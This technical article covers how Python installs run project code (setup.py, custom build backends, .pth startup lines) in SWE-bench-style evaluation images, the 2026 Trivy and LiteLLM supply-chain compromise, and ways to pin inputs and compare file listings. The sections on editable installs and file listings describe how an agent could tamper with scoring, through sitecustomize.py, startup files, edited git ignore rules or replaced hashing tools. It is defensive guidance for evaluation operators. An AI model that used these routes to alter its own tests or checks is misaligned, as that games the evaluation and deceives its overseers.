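`setup.py` is an ordinary Python program that calls a function named `setup` with details such as the project's name and version. Setuptools runs the whole program to get these details whenever the file exists, even if `pyproject.toml` already contains them. In Debian's *build_meta.py*, an older copy of the setuptools backend's source code, the backend sets the command line to `egg_info` and reads `setup.py` when `pip` requests build requirements. It then passes the text to `exec`, which runs it as Python code, with no restriction on what the text may contain.

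The following file makes this visible by appending the time, the user's name and the current setuptools command to a text file in the user's home folder, and does nothing else.

```python
# setup.py
import datetime, getpass, pathlib, sys
from setuptools import setup

log = pathlib.Path.home() / "setup-ran.txt"
with log.open("a") as f:
    now = datetime.datetime.now().isoformat(timespec="seconds")
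    print(now, getpass.getuser(), sys.argv[1], file=f)

setup(name="install-demo", version="0.1", py_modules=[])
```

After `pip install -e .` in a folder that contains only this file, `setup-ran.txt` has three lines of this kind:

```
2026-12-05T10:14:02 alice egg_info
2026-12-05T10:14:02 alice dist_info
2026-12-05T10:14:03 alice editable_wheel
```

Each line comes from one hook. The `egg_info` run determined the build requirements, the `dist_info` run produced the metadata, and only the `editable_wheel` run built anything. `pip` reports a normal installation and doesn't mention the text file. Running `pip uninstall install-demo` removes the package but leaves `setup-ran.txt` behind, because `pip` has no record of what the program wrote outside the wheel.

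### Downloads and dry runs

Running `pip download --no-deps .` in the same folder installs nothing, but it still adds an `egg_info` line and a `dist_info` line. According to pip's documentation, `pip download` performs the same resolution as `pip install`, which means it searches for a set of compatible package versions. This search requires each candidate's dependencies, and for a source distribution `pip` gets them from the backend, which may run `setup.py`. If one version doesn't fit and `pip` tries an older one, the operator can end up running code from releases that `pip` never installs.

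Experienced people have made this mistake. Knechtel retells the case of Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, a security researcher who in 2022 wanted to find out which packages interfered with floating-point arithmetic, the usual way computers calculate with fractions. Dolan-Gavitt set out to run `pip install --dry-run` on all 397,267 packages then on PyPI, believing that a dry run would only report what `pip` would do. But it also ran various packages' `setup.py` files. One package saved two cartoon pictures in the researcher's home folder, and another tried to use `sudo`. Many of the packages were available as wheels, so the dry run executed code from fewer packages than the total suggests.

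Embrace The Red's *Malicious Python Packages and Code Execution via pip download* reproduced code execution during `pip download` with a test package that prints a greeting. When `pip` downloaded the source archive from a private test server, it displayed the greeting only with `-v`. The code didn't run when `pip` used a wheel. To read a source distribution before installing it, without running its code, an operator can download the file from PyPI's website or with a program such as `curl`, then unpack it by hand.

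### The older path in benchmark images

Before `pip` adopted the PEPs, it called `setup.py` directly. An editable install ran `setup.py develop`. For an ordinary install, `pip` first tried to build a wheel, and if that failed, it ran `setup.py install`, which the pip 21.3.1 documentation page *setup.py (legacy)* calls a direct installation. Both commands wrote directly into Python's package folder, whereas a modern backend builds a wheel that `pip` then installs. The change made installs more predictable but not much safer, since the project's code still runs with the same rights.

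`pip` 23.1 dropped `setup.py install`. Version 24.2, released in July 2024, deprecated `setup.py develop`, and one of the maintainers wrote in *What's new in pip 24.2* (2024) that version 25.0 would remove it. According to the *Announcement* (2025) from the Python Packaging Authority (PyPA), the group behind `pip`, the team postponed this twice, then removed both `setup.py develop` and the old command for building wheels in version 25.3. `pip` no longer calls `setup.py`, but setuptools still does, so the demonstration above works on a current `pip`.

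Benchmark images often can't use the newer path. The Django task requires Python 3.6, and the last `pip` to support that version was 21.3.1. `pip` 25.3 needs Python 3.9 or later, and 26.1 dropped 3.9 as well, according to LWN's *pip 26.1 released* (2026). Editable installs under PEP 660 need setuptools 64 or later, which doesn't run on Python 3.6 either. In the Django image, `pip install -e .` therefore runs `setup.py develop`, and the demonstration file would record `egg_info` and `develop`.

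Some benchmark scripts explicitly select the old behavior. SWE-bench's settings for scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, pass `--no-use-pep517`, which turns the newer interface off. `pip` 25.3 removed this option, so the command fails on current versions and the image has to keep an old `pip`. Old versions also miss security fixes. Version 25.3 fixed a flaw, CVE-2025-8869, in how `pip` handles symbolic links when it unpacks archives on older Pythons, but an image with Python 3.6 can't install that release. The flaw adds little risk for source distributions, because an attacker whose archive `pip` is about to build can run code anyway.

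### Projects without a setup.py

Since `pyproject.toml` is a settings file and not a program, it is tempting to conclude that a project without `setup.py` is safe to install. There is some truth in this. If such a project uses a well-known backend and adds no code of its own to the build, the only code that runs is the backend's, which many more people have examined. But `pyproject.toml` can name any program as the backend, including one in the project's own repository:

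```
[build-system]
requires = ["setuptools"]
build-backend = "backend"
backend-path = ["_custom_build"]
```

With these lines, which come from setuptools' *Build System Support*, `pip` imports `_custom_build/backend.py` from the repository. Smith and Kluyver added this feature for backends that build themselves and for projects whose build is too specialised to be worth publishing separately. They required the backend's folder to be inside the source tree, so a commit hash covers its code, but that code comes from the same person who could have written a harmful `setup.py`. It also runs slightly earlier than `setup.py` would, because `pip` imports the backend before calling any of its hooks.

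Knechtel built a small source archive with correct metadata and without setuptools. Its build backend was a single line that stopped the program with a message saying arbitrary code could have run. Running `pip download --no-deps` on the archive printed that message, followed by a note that the error was probably not a problem with `pip`.

Standard backends also let a project add its own code. Veracode's *Modern Python Build Hooks* describes harmless tests with the popular Python project managers Hatch, PDM and Poetry. In each test, the added code wrote a short text file during installation. The "build hooks" in the title are a project's own additions to a backend, not the PEP 517 hooks, which are the functions that `pip` calls.

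| Tool | What switches the code on | File that runs |
|---|---|---|
| Hatch | one line in `pyproject.toml`, `[tool.hatch.build.targets.wheel.hooks.custom]` | `hatch_build.py`, unless the settings name another |
| PDM | the file's presence in the top folder | `pdm_build.py`, unless the settings name another |
| Poetry | an undocumented `build` setting in `pyproject.toml` | any file; the test used `BUILD.md` |

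The Poetry test is the hardest for a reviewer because the file `BUILD.md` looks like documentation and a search for `.py` files would miss it. `pip`'s output looked normal in all three tests.

A build also has to run code to compile extensions. Many scientific packages contain parts written in C or C++ for speed, and the backend has to run a compiler on them. The build may also download files. In the versions of Matplotlib that SWE-bench uses, the installation code normally downloads the source of FreeType, a font library, and compiles it too. Matplotlib checks that download against a hash, but other projects need not do the same.

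### What build isolation separates

`pip` builds packages in what its documentation calls an isolated environment, but the isolation only affects which Python packages the build can import. `pip` installs the build dependencies in a temporary folder and adds that folder to `sys.path`, the list of places where Python looks for modules. The build still runs under the user's account, with the same access to files and the network. The demonstration file ran in such an environment and still wrote to the user's home folder.

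Smith and Kluyver gave two reasons for isolation, neither of which concerns attackers. First, isolation lets one command install two packages that need conflicting versions of the same build tool, such as `pbr` 1.8.1 and 1.7.2. Second, it forces package authors to list everything their build needs, because a build that relies on something unlisted that the author happens to have installed will fail for the author too. They compared the second reason to a public health measure and wrote of enforcing "hygiene on package authors".

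Even this limited separation can fail. Lightrun's *pypa pip system setuptools leaks into isolated build environment* reproduces a bug report in which the setuptools version installed on the user's system turned up inside the isolated environment during an editable install. `pip` 26.2 has an experimental option, `--use-feature=venv-isolation`, which instead gives each build a standard virtual environment, a folder with its own set of Python packages (PyPA, *Announcement*, 2026). This may prevent such leaks, but code running in the virtual environment can still read the operator's SSH keys.

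The `--no-build-isolation` option turns off `pip`'s build isolation, and build scripts for older scientific packages often use it. It can make a build depend on whatever the operator has installed, which makes the build harder to repeat. Reviewers sometimes treat the option as a warning sign, but it gives malicious code hardly any additional power. Limits on file and network access have to come from outside `pip`, for example from a container.

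### Which commands run project code

uv, a newer installer from the company Astral, behaves much like `pip` in this respect. By default it builds source distributions "for both resolving and installing, running arbitrary code", as the developer who introduced its `--no-build` option put it in uv's *Add `--no-build` (#358)*. The command `uv sync` sets up everything a project needs in one step, and Astral's documentation states that it also installs the project itself as an editable package, unless the project defines no build system.

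| Command | Does code from a source package run? |
|---|---|
| `pip install .` | yes |
| `pip install -e .` | yes, every time |
| `pip install --dry-run NAME` | yes, if `pip` selects a source distribution |
| `pip download NAME` | yes, if `pip` selects a source distribution |
| `pip wheel .` | yes; this command exists to build |
| `pip install FILE.whl` | not for this package, but a dependency may exist only as source |
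| `pip install --only-binary :all: NAME` | no; `pip` stops with an error if there is no wheel |
| `pip install --only-binary :all: .` | yes, for the project in the folder |
| `uv sync` | yes, for a project with a build system and for any dependency that exists only as source |
| `uv sync --no-build` | no; uv refuses source distributions and Git builds |

The `--only-binary` option, used in two of the rows, controls only which files `pip` may choose from an index. If the operator names a folder or a Git address, `pip` builds what it finds there, even though its documentation describes the option as "Do not use source packages". Operators can confirm this for their own version by running the command on the demonstration file and checking `setup-ran.txt` for new lines.

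Since version 25.3, a `pip` dry run no longer downloads whole packages if the index offers their metadata separately, according to PyPA's announcement. This saves time, but PyPI extracts the metadata from wheels, so source distributions can still run code. Neither that announcement nor the one for version 26.2 lists a change to how `pip download` treats source distributions.

### Defect or design

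Maintainers of Python's packaging tools and researchers who study the tools' security disagree about whether any of this needs fixing. Separating installing from downloading makes the dispute easier to judge.

The case for `pip`'s present install design is strong. A contributor to the Python forum thread *Addressing dependency version confusion exploit chain* wrote that `pip` "by design downloads and runs arbitrary code from the internet". The contributor argued that Python's package system exists to make sharing code easy, hoped that sharing would take priority if it ever conflicted with security, and suggested that organisations with strict requirements could pay for them. The technical argument does not depend on those priorities. Someone has to run a compiler before a package with C code can work, and an operator who installs a package presumably means to use it, at which point its code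 runs anyway. Knechtel, a critic of `pip`, concedes both points.

The second argument is less convincing for benchmarks than for ordinary software. An operator may build an image on a machine that holds passwords, then run the tests in a sandbox that holds none. Installing the benchmark on the build machine then gives its code access that it would never have during the tests.

Downloading differs from installing because people often download a package to read it before they run it. `pip`'s maintainers have explained that they can't assume a source archive is labelled correctly. A file called `foo-1.0.tar.gz` might contain version 2.0 of a project called `bar`, and for a long time `pip` could find out only by querying the backend. The user who opened the thread *Pip download (just the source packages, no building, no metadata, etc.)* had to install two other packages just to download the source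 of pandas, a library for data tables. Someone replied in the thread that they doubted `pip` performed this check on purpose during a download, and called it a side effect of the implementation.

Two later standards removed most of the justification for this check. PEP 643 lets a source distribution carry metadata that a later build may not contradict, and PEP 625 fixes the form of the file name so tools can read the name and version from it. In February 2025, Knechtel tested whether the check accomplished anything. The test archive's file name, folder name, settings file and metadata file each gave a different name and version. `pip` 25.0 called the backend, used the name it returned and reported a successful download without flagging the contradictions. It is hard to justify running a stranger's code to verify a name if `pip` then ignores the result.

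Knechtel traced the behavior back to `pip` 0.2, more than 16 years earlier, and found the first direct complaint, from 2012. The main report dates from 2014. `pip`'s maintainers closed it to further comments in August 2022, saying that anyone who submitted a working change could restart the discussion. The obstacle does seem to be the work involved. Few maintainers defended the behavior as desirable, but the download command shares its code with the install command, and volunteers would have to separate the two.

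Another proposal would make `pip install` use only wheels by default, unless the operator allows source. pypackaging-native's *unexpected fromsource builds* reports that `pip`'s maintainers agreed with this direction. However, *Preventing unwanted attempts to build sdists*, another forum thread, warns that any rule for ignoring source distributions would probably break someone's existing setup. It also notes that some popular projects have stopped publishing source to spare their users failed builds. This is a problem for reviewers, who need the source. A wheel with compiled parts is much harder to inspect, and even if it includes the C files, a reviewer can't tell by looking whether the machine code was compiled from them.

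nab, a newer Python packaging tool, takes a middle course. According to nab's *Build policy*, it may run the backend of a project in a local folder, but by default it only reads static metadata from source distributions on PyPI and from Git addresses. The operator has to allow a build from a remote source explicitly. The rule fits the way most people think about trust, since they have usually chosen the local folder themselves. A benchmark operator is an exception. The Django folder is local by the time the install starts, but a script put it there, and the operator may never have looked inside.

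### Why benchmarks can't insist on wheels

Veracode and Knechtel both recommend `--only-binary :all:` as the main defence, which is good advice for ordinary use. A benchmark like SWE-bench can't follow it completely because its tasks use commits between releases, such as Django at `3a9f192b…`, and projects publish wheels on PyPI only for releases.

A wheel of the nearest release wouldn't help much either. It might already contain the fix, or lack a feature the tests need. Installing it would also put a copy of the code in Python's package folder, so the tests could import that copy instead of the source the model changed.

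Some operators avoid the install by adding the source folder to `PYTHONPATH`, an environment variable that tells Python where else to look for modules, so none of the project's build code runs. This can work for a project written entirely in Python, but an install also creates command-line programs and the metadata that tells other packages which version is present. Tests that use either will fail, and a project with compiled parts usually can't be imported. The operator would also have to check that each project works without an install, because tests that fail for lack of one look much like tests that fail because the model didn't solve the task.

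Dependencies are easier to control than the project itself. Since `--only-binary` doesn't apply to a named folder, the following command builds the repository but takes everything that comes from the index as a wheel:

```
python -m pip install --only-binary :all: -e .
```

This reduces the number of parties whose build code runs from possibly dozens to two, the project and its backend. It can fail with old commits, which may need old versions of a dependency that are available only as source. The operator can then permit source for that one package by adding `--no-binary` and its name, which at least produces a short list of packages whose code needs reading. uv's `--no-build` is too strict because it would also block the benchmark's own repository.

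## What an editable install leaves in place

When `pip install -e .` finishes, `site-packages`, the folder where Python keeps installed packages, contains the project's metadata and something that directs Python to the source folder, but hardly any of the project's code. In the simplest case, this is a `.pth` text file whose only line is the project folder's path, as described in the *Implementation Details* of editables, a library that build backends can use for editable installs. In the Django image, which uses the older `setup.py develop`, the file is `easy-install.pth` and the line is `/testbed`.

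### The pinned hash and the code that runs

Python loads Django from whatever `/testbed` contains at the time. The following session in a disposable container demonstrates this by adding a harmless line to the source:

```
$ cd /tmp
$ python -c 'import django; print(django.__file__)'
/testbed/django/__init__.py
$ echo 'print("edited copy")' >> /testbed/django/__init__.py
$ python -c 'import django'
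edited copy
$ git -C /testbed rev-parse HEAD
3a9f192b131f7a9b0fe5783c684b23015fa67cc8
```

The last command still prints the pinned hash, because it reports the current commit and nobody has committed the edit. Editable installs are meant to pick up such edits, and Holth and Bidoul wrote that users expect changes to Python code in the source folder to take effect without reinstalling. In an evaluation, the agent's next test run therefore uses the edited code, and so does the scoring step if it runs on the same folder. After the first edit, the hash identifies only the code the agent started from.

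Some edits have no effect until someone reinstalls the project. According to setuptools' *Development Mode (a.k.a. “Editable Installs”)*, these include new dependencies and metadata changes, and compiled extensions may not update either. If an agent fixes a bug in a library's C code, the tests can keep running the old compiled version and fail a correct fix. A harness can avoid this by reinstalling the project before the tests, but that runs `setup.py` again, including any changes the agent has made to it.

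The harness can change in the same way. Users who follow SWE-bench's instructions install it with `-e` on the host, so running `git pull` or switching branches in its folder changes the scoring code without a reinstall. `pip list` may still show the old version number because it reads the metadata from the original install.

### How .pth files work

Python runs the `site` module whenever it starts, unless the user passes `-S`. According to the Python documentation page *site*, the module reads the `.pth` files in each `site-packages` folder in alphabetical order, including those in the user's home folder. If a line names an existing folder, `site` adds it to `sys.path`, so Python also looks for modules there. If a line begins with `import` followed by a space or tab, `site` executes it as Python code.

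A semicolon separates statements in Python, so an import line can do much more than import a module. A participant in the forum thread *Idea* recalled that Python's developers had added these lines for Zope, an early web framework, and that programmers only later remembered the semicolon. A new virtual environment is a safe place to try one:

```
$ python3 -m venv demo
$ cd demo/lib/python3*/site-packages
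$ echo 'import sys; print("startup code ran", file=sys.stderr)' > demo.pth
$ ../../../bin/python -c 'print("hello")'
startup code ran
hello
```

The line runs even though the last command doesn't import any installed package. It would also run before a test runner or a scoring script in the same environment. In March 2026, a malicious release of the Python package LiteLLM used a `.pth` file to run code this way.

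After reading the `.pth` files, `site` tries to import two modules, `sitecustomize` and `usercustomize`, which administrators and users can write to adjust Python's startup. By then `sys.path` includes the source folder of a plain editable install. If a patch adds `sitecustomize.py` at the top of the Django repository, Python will run it at every start, unless it finds another module with that name first. A `.pth` file in the same place would do nothing, because `site` only reads those in the `site-packages` folders.

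### Three forms of editable install

Setuptools can connect Python to the source folder in three ways, and only one requires code to run when Python starts. A Setuptools developer explained the choice in *Idea*.

| Form | When setuptools uses it | Needs an executable line? | New files in the source folder |
|---|---|---|---|
| plain path | the project keeps its packages in a separate `src` folder | no | Python can import them at once |
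| link tree | the operator asks for "strict" mode | no | Python can't import them until the next install |
| import finder | the packages are at the top of the repository, or the layout is complicated | yes | Python can import them if they are inside an existing package |

A link tree is a folder of links to the original files, and a `.pth` file adds that folder to `sys.path`. Link trees are a poor choice for scoring because a correct fix that adds a new module would fail, since the new module would have no link. An import finder is a small program that Python uses to locate each of the project's packages, and an import line has to load it at startup. Django's package is at the top of its repository, so a current version of setuptools would normally use a finder for it.

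The plain path exposes more of the repository than the finder does, though a reviewer may be uneasy about the finder's executable line. The path makes everything at the top of the folder importable, including `setup.py` and the `sitecustomize.py` file described above. A finder for Django covers only Django's own packages. Setuptools doesn't guarantee which form it will use, so an operator who needs to know has to look in `site-packages`.

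The maintainer of editables plans to offer another method, which needs no startup code. This method puts a small file with the module's name in `site-packages`. When a program imports the module, that file loads the real module from the source folder and replaces itself with it.

### PEP 829 and the end of import lines

Warsaw (2026), in *PEP 829*, proposed moving startup code out of `.pth` files and into separate files with names ending in `.start`. Python 3.15, which came out on October 9, 2026, includes the change, according to Python documentation's *What’s new in Python 3.15*. Each line of a `.start` file names a function in an importable module, for example `mypkg.startup:initialize`. Python first adds all the folders from the `.pth` files to `sys.path`, then calls these functions. Import lines in `.pth` files will stop working gradually:

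| Python version | What happens to an import line in `demo.pth` |
|---|---|
| 3.14 and earlier | Python runs it |
| 3.15 to 3.17 | Python runs it unless there is a `demo.start` in the same folder |
| 3.18 and 3.19 | Python ignores it without a message |
| 3.20 | Python ignores it and prints a warning |

Lines that name folders will keep working, so editable installs that use a plain path or a link tree are unaffected. Setuptools' import finder depends on an import line and will need a replacement before Python 3.18. It is an exception to the conclusion in the Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *What is PEP 829?* that editable installs are unaffected because they only extend the path. The maintainer of editables, whose import hook has the same problem, wrote in the forum thread *PEP 829* that they would probably switch at a convenient time, perhaps only when import lines stop working. The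 Django image is unaffected because Python 3.6 will always run import lines.

Python's developers disagree about whether the change improves security. In the thread *PEP 829*, core developer Nick Coghlan named two benefits: once import lines are gone, a package's file listing will show whether it contains startup code, and security tools that monitor Python should recognise such code more easily. Another participant replied that both benefits help with auditing but don't make it any safer to install a package. A third, who is often asked to judge whether packages are malicious, wrote that moving the code had "zero impact on safety".

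Paul Moore, the maintainer of editables, suggested a simpler alternative in *PEP 829*, in which Python could limit import lines to importing a single named module. Reviewers would then find the startup code in an ordinary file, and Python wouldn't need a new format.

Removing startup files wouldn't stop an attacker who can already install a package. Filipe Laíns, another core developer, argued in *Development log* (2026) that Python has to trust the files on the machine, and that a malicious package could instead replace a module that many programs import. A participant in *Idea* demonstrated a similar trick with a package that installed a command called `pathlib.py`. The next time they ran `pip --help`, Python loaded that file instead of its own `pathlib` module. Laíns advised treating the whole environment as compromised once anyone has installed a malicious package in it.

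The Steering Council, the elected group that decides on such proposals, accepted PEP 829 but asked Warsaw to acknowledge that malicious packages could still run code at startup. The critics are right that the change won't prevent attacks, but it will make startup code easier to find, which helps operators who compare file listings. Operators whose images use Python 3.17 or earlier still have to read the `.pth` files as well.

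### Choosing an install for an evaluation

An editable install is usually the practical choice for a repository that an agent has to repair. Agents edit files and rerun the tests, often dozens of times, and with a regular install they would have to reinstall the project after every change. An agent that skipped this step would be testing the old code.

An ordinary install from a pinned commit is better for code that should stay the same throughout a run, such as the harness. `pip install .` copies the code into `site-packages`, so later changes to the source folder don't affect the copy. Any program with write access to `site-packages` can still alter it, though. Python may also import the source instead of the copy. For example, running `python -m pytest` at the top of the Django repository imports the source there, because Python looks in the current folder first. Printing `django.__file__`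 from within a test shows which copy the tests use.

The harness can score the agent's work in a fresh container, as SWE-bench's harness does, whether or not the install was editable. The container receives the agent's patch, which can still contain harmful code, but none of the agent's other changes, such as altered dependencies, added `.pth` files or programs left running.

Reusing the image is quicker than building a new one, and it keeps the dependencies the same. A rebuild may download newer versions of anything the build script doesn't pin, and the tests could then fail for reasons unrelated to the patch. If the patch changes compiled code or metadata, the harness can reinstall just the project in the fresh container, with `--no-deps` to leave the installed dependencies unchanged. An exact repeat also requires the same versions of the build tools.

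### Taking and comparing a file listing

Some harnesses run the tests in the container where the agent worked. In those cases, the operator can record a hash of every file after the install and again before scoring, then compare the two lists. Differences that the task doesn't explain suggest that something is wrong.

Each package installed from a wheel already comes with a partial list, a file called `RECORD` that contains the hashes of the package's files. In *Idea*, a participant proposed a `pip` audit command that would look for files that don't match `RECORD` and for `.pth` files that contain code. Another pointed out that `pip` is usually installed in the environment it would be checking, so a malicious package could tamper with the audit. An agent with administrator rights in a container could also replace the container's `find` or `sha256sum`. `RECORD` also doesn't cover the source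 folder of an editable install.

The commands below avoid these problems by copying the files to a Linux host and hashing them there, without running any of them. They are written for a container named `run1` with SWE-bench's usual folders.

```
listing() (
  cd "$1" || exit
  find . -type f -print0 | LC_ALL=C sort -z | xargs -0 sha256sum
  find . -type l -printf 'link to %l  %p\n' | LC_ALL=C sort
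)

# after the install, before the agent starts
mkdir before
docker cp run1:/testbed before/source
docker cp run1:/opt/miniconda3/envs/testbed before/python
listing before > before.txt

# after the agent has finished
docker stop run1
mkdir after
docker cp run1:/testbed after/source
docker cp run1:/opt/miniconda3/envs/testbed after/python
listing after > after.txt

diff before.txt after.txt
docker diff run1
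```

The second folder contains the whole Python environment, including the standard library and the installed commands, because malicious code can be in those too. Stopping the container ends any program the agent left running. `docker diff` prints the path of every file that differs from the image, including files outside the two folders, such as any in the `site-packages` folder in the user's home. The command doesn't cover folders the operator has mounted from the host.

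The task asked for changes to Django's source, and each should also appear in the submitted patch. A new or changed `.pth` or `.start` file needs reading before anyone accepts the score, as does a module called `sitecustomize` or `usercustomize`. There are usually few such files. One participant in *Idea* found only two `.pth` files in an environment with many packages, one from setuptools and one from coverage, which measures how much of a program its tests execute. Changes to other installed packages can be innocent, for instance if the agent installed a tool it needed, but the tests may then have run with software that the task author didn't choose.

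An ordinary test run also adds many files in folders called `__pycache__`, where Python stores compiled copies of modules. Leaving these files out of the comparison is safe only if the harness deletes the folders before scoring, because Python normally runs a compiled copy if the date and size recorded in it match those of the source file.

`git status` is quicker, but it isn't a reliable substitute for the listing. It doesn't cover `site-packages`, and an agent can hide new files in the repository by editing Git's ignore rules. Running it on the copied folder is also risky, because the settings in `.git` can make Git start a program on the host.

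## Fixing the inputs that the commit hash does not cover

In the Django task, the commit hash stays the same even if someone changes the rest of the image, the dataset that names the image, or the harness that runs it.

### Fixed and floating inputs

An input is fixed if an operator who fetches it again next month will get either the same bytes or an error, and floating if they might get different bytes.

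| Input | How the Django task names it | Fixed or floating | What would fix it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Django's source | full commit hash | fixed | nothing more needed |
| base system | the tag `ubuntu:22.04` | floating | image digest |
| system packages | names passed to `apt install` | floating | a dated copy of the package archive |
| Miniconda installer | a version number in the file name | version fixed, file unchecked | SHA-256 hash of the file |
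| Python and `pip` | `python=3.6` | floating within the series | exact version and build |
| Python dependencies | ranges such as `asgiref >= 3.3.2` | floating | hash-checked list |
| packages those dependencies need | not named | floating | the same list |
| build requirements | a minimum version or none | floating | build constraints, or the same list |
| prebuilt image | the tag `latest` | floating | image digest |
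| dataset | current version on Hugging Face | floating | revision hash |
| harness and its dependencies | current commit, mostly without version limits | floating | commit hash and lockfile |

An Epoch AI engineer who rebuilt SWE-bench's images found that its Dockerfiles, the scripts from which Docker builds an image, generally don't pin their dependencies. Two operators who build the same task from the same commit on different days can therefore end up with different images. The installer also varies between tasks, because conda installs a version of `pip` that matches each task's Python. A Django task from 2015 gets `pip` 10, and the engineer lost a day to a cache setting that crashes versions older than 19.

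Docker's cache can hide unpinned inputs. Docker stores the result of each build command and reuses it until that command or an earlier one changes, so an unpinned `apt install` line may give the same packages on a laptop for months. Temporary cloud machines, such as those Epoch uses to run its evaluations, start with an empty cache, so anyone who builds images on them gets that day's packages every time. An operator can check how much an image's packages change by building it twice with `--no-cache`, a week apart, and comparing the output of `pip freeze` and `dpkg -l`.

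### From Trivy to LiteLLM, March 2026

In March 2026, attackers used one project's floating input to break into another project. They began with Trivy, a security scanner from Aqua Security. According to the company's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), the attackers stole a privileged access token from Trivy's GitHub automation in late February. The Trivy team disclosed the theft on March 1 and replaced its credentials, but some old credentials stayed valid.

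On March 19, at about 17:43 UTC, the attackers moved 76 of the 77 version tags of `trivy-action`, which runs Trivy in GitHub workflows, and all seven tags of `setup-trivy`, which installs it. They also published a malicious Trivy 0.69.4. GitHub's *Trivy ecosystem supply chain was briefly compromised* (2026) reports exposure of about three hours for Trivy 0.69.4, four for `setup-trivy` and twelve for `trivy-action`. The forged commits behind the `trivy-action` tags copied the originals' author, dates and message, so they looked normal in Git's log. But they were unsigned, and commits dated 2021 had a parent from March 2026.

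LiteLLM is a Python library that lets a program call many companies' models through one interface, and agent frameworks often depend on it. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) names three weaknesses in LiteLLM's release process: it ran Trivy without pinning a version, kept long-lived publishing credentials in environment variables, and ran all its steps in one shared environment. Dholakia and Jaff believe a compromised Trivy read the credentials from that environment.

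On March 24, at 10:39 UTC, the attackers uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 to PyPI, and 1.82.8 followed 13 minutes later. Both versions collected SSH keys, cloud logins and environment variables. The code in 1.82.7 ran only if a program imported LiteLLM's proxy server. Version 1.82.8 also contained a `.pth` file, so its code ran whenever Python started. The main branch of LiteLLM's GitHub repository contained no malicious code, so an operator could have reviewed that source carefully, then run `pip install litellm` and still installed the malicious code.

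Accounts differ on how long the two versions were available. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives about 40 minutes, and FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* gives 46, with PyPI's quarantine at 11:25 UTC. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes, including 1 hour and 19 minutes before the first user report. PyPI imposed the quarantine, so its figure is the best available. If PyPI counts from 10:39, the first report arrived at about 11:58, half an hour after FutureSearch's time for the quarantine. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* (2026) also supports a longer period of roughly three hours. Operators checking old logs should use the widest range, and LiteLLM warned anyone who had installed or upgraded the package between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC.

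PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions in 152 minutes. FutureSearch's lower figure of 46,996 covers only 46 minutes. PyPI also estimated that 40–50% of LiteLLM installs had no pinned version and fetched the newest one, since the malicious versions were downloaded about 780 times a minute and LiteLLM normally has about 1,700 installs a minute. The number of victims is harder to determine, because automated jobs download the same package repeatedly and version 1.82.7 did nothing in programs that never imported the proxy.

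### Which operators installed it

An operator was at risk only if they installed or rebuilt something during those hours and their version rules allowed the new release. FutureSearch found 2,337 packages on PyPI that list LiteLLM as a dependency, and 2,054 of them (88%) accepted the malicious versions. Of those, 1,388 set only a minimum version, as the Django task does for `asgiref`, and another 383 had an upper limit that still allowed the malicious versions, such as `<2.0`. These figures leave out packages that depend on LiteLLM only through another package.

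Rebuilding the Django image that morning would have been harmless, since Django doesn't use LiteLLM. LiteLLM was more likely to be installed through an agent or harness on the host, where the model API keys are.

| What the operator did while the versions were available | LiteLLM version in use |
|---|---|
| kept using an environment from the day before | an older, clean one |
| installed with the rule `litellm >= 1.80` | a malicious one |
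| installed an agent that lists `litellm` without a limit | a malicious one |
| installed from a lockfile made earlier | an older, clean one |
| made a new lockfile | a malicious one, recorded with a valid hash |
| installed with a three-day cut-off | an older, clean one |

LangWatch's *A note on the LiteLLM vulnerability* (2026) is an example of the fourth row. The company, which makes a tool for evaluating language models, says its lockfiles kept the release out.

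### Hash-checked lists and lockfiles

A requirements file can give an exact version of each package together with the SHA-256 hash of the file to install:

```
asgiref==3.3.2 \
    --hash=sha256:<64 hexadecimal digits>
```

With `--require-hashes`, `pip` stops if a downloaded file doesn't match its listed hash, or if any package it needs is missing from the list, including dependencies of dependencies. The Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *LiteLLM supply chain attack and securing Python dependencies* argues that hash pinning alone would not have caught the malicious LiteLLM, which was a real PyPI upload with valid hashes. That is true of a list made during the attack. A list made the day before would have kept the malware out, but its version number alone would have been enough to do so. The hash adds protection when a mirror or an attacker on the network supplies a different file under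 the same version number.

Someone still has to check that the listed file is the right one. After the attack, LiteLLM checked its releases from 1.78.0 to 1.82.6 by comparing the contents of each published package with the corresponding Git commit.

A lockfile is a tool-generated file that records the same information for a whole project. uv writes `uv.lock`, and `pip` can write `pylock.toml`, a standard format meant to work across tools, with its experimental `pip lock` command. According to PyPI, the output of `pip freeze` doesn't count as a lockfile because it contains versions but no hashes.

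Operators can easily bypass a lockfile without noticing. If a harness repository contains `uv.lock` but the instructions are to run `pip install -e .`, `pip` ignores the lockfile and follows the version ranges in `pyproject.toml`. Each operator may then run different package versions from those the harness developers tested. `uv sync --locked` uses the lockfile and stops if it no longer matches the project's settings. FutureSearch points out that a library's lockfile protects only the library's own developers, because the installer chooses versions again when someone installs the library as a dependency.

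### Why build requirements escape

A lockfile usually covers what a project needs at runtime but tends to leave out build requirements such as setuptools, partly because the complete list may not be known until the build backend has run. Version 1.0 of the `pylock.toml` format has no field for them, and `uv.lock` doesn't normally list them. Most users never notice because they install their dependencies as prebuilt wheels, but SWE-bench's tasks need a source build.

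Hash checking leaves the same gap. `pip` can verify the hash of a source distribution and then, to build it, download the newest setuptools that the project allows without checking the hash of that download.

One remedy is a build constraints file, which restricts the versions that `pip` may install for a build. Since version 25.3, `pip` accepts one through `--build-constraint`, and uv has a similar option. The constraints only apply to packages named in the file, so if the operator omits a package, its version can still change between builds.

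The older `pip` in the Django image lacks this option, but the following commands work there too:

```
python -m pip install --require-hashes --only-binary :all: -r requirements.txt
python -m pip install --no-deps --no-build-isolation -e .
```

`requirements.txt` has to include setuptools and anything else the build needs. The first command checks the hash of every package in the file and installs them all. The second builds the project using only those packages, so a missing build requirement causes an error instead of a silent download. The project needs its own command because `pip` can't hash-check an editable install, which has no single file to hash.

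### Cut-off dates

Package installers can also ignore everything uploaded after a certain time, using `--exclude-newer` in uv or `--uploaded-prior-to` in `pip` 26.0 and later. The limit can be a fixed date or a period such as three days. PyPI announced support for such periods in `pip` 26.1.

The two forms have different uses. A period keeps out releases that nobody has had time to examine, but the chosen versions still change from week to week. A fixed date makes the choice repeatable, and for an old task the operator can set it close to the date of the commit, to get the packages that the developers were using. This command chooses versions as of December 1 and records their hashes:

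```
uv pip compile requirements.in --generate-hashes --only-binary :all: \
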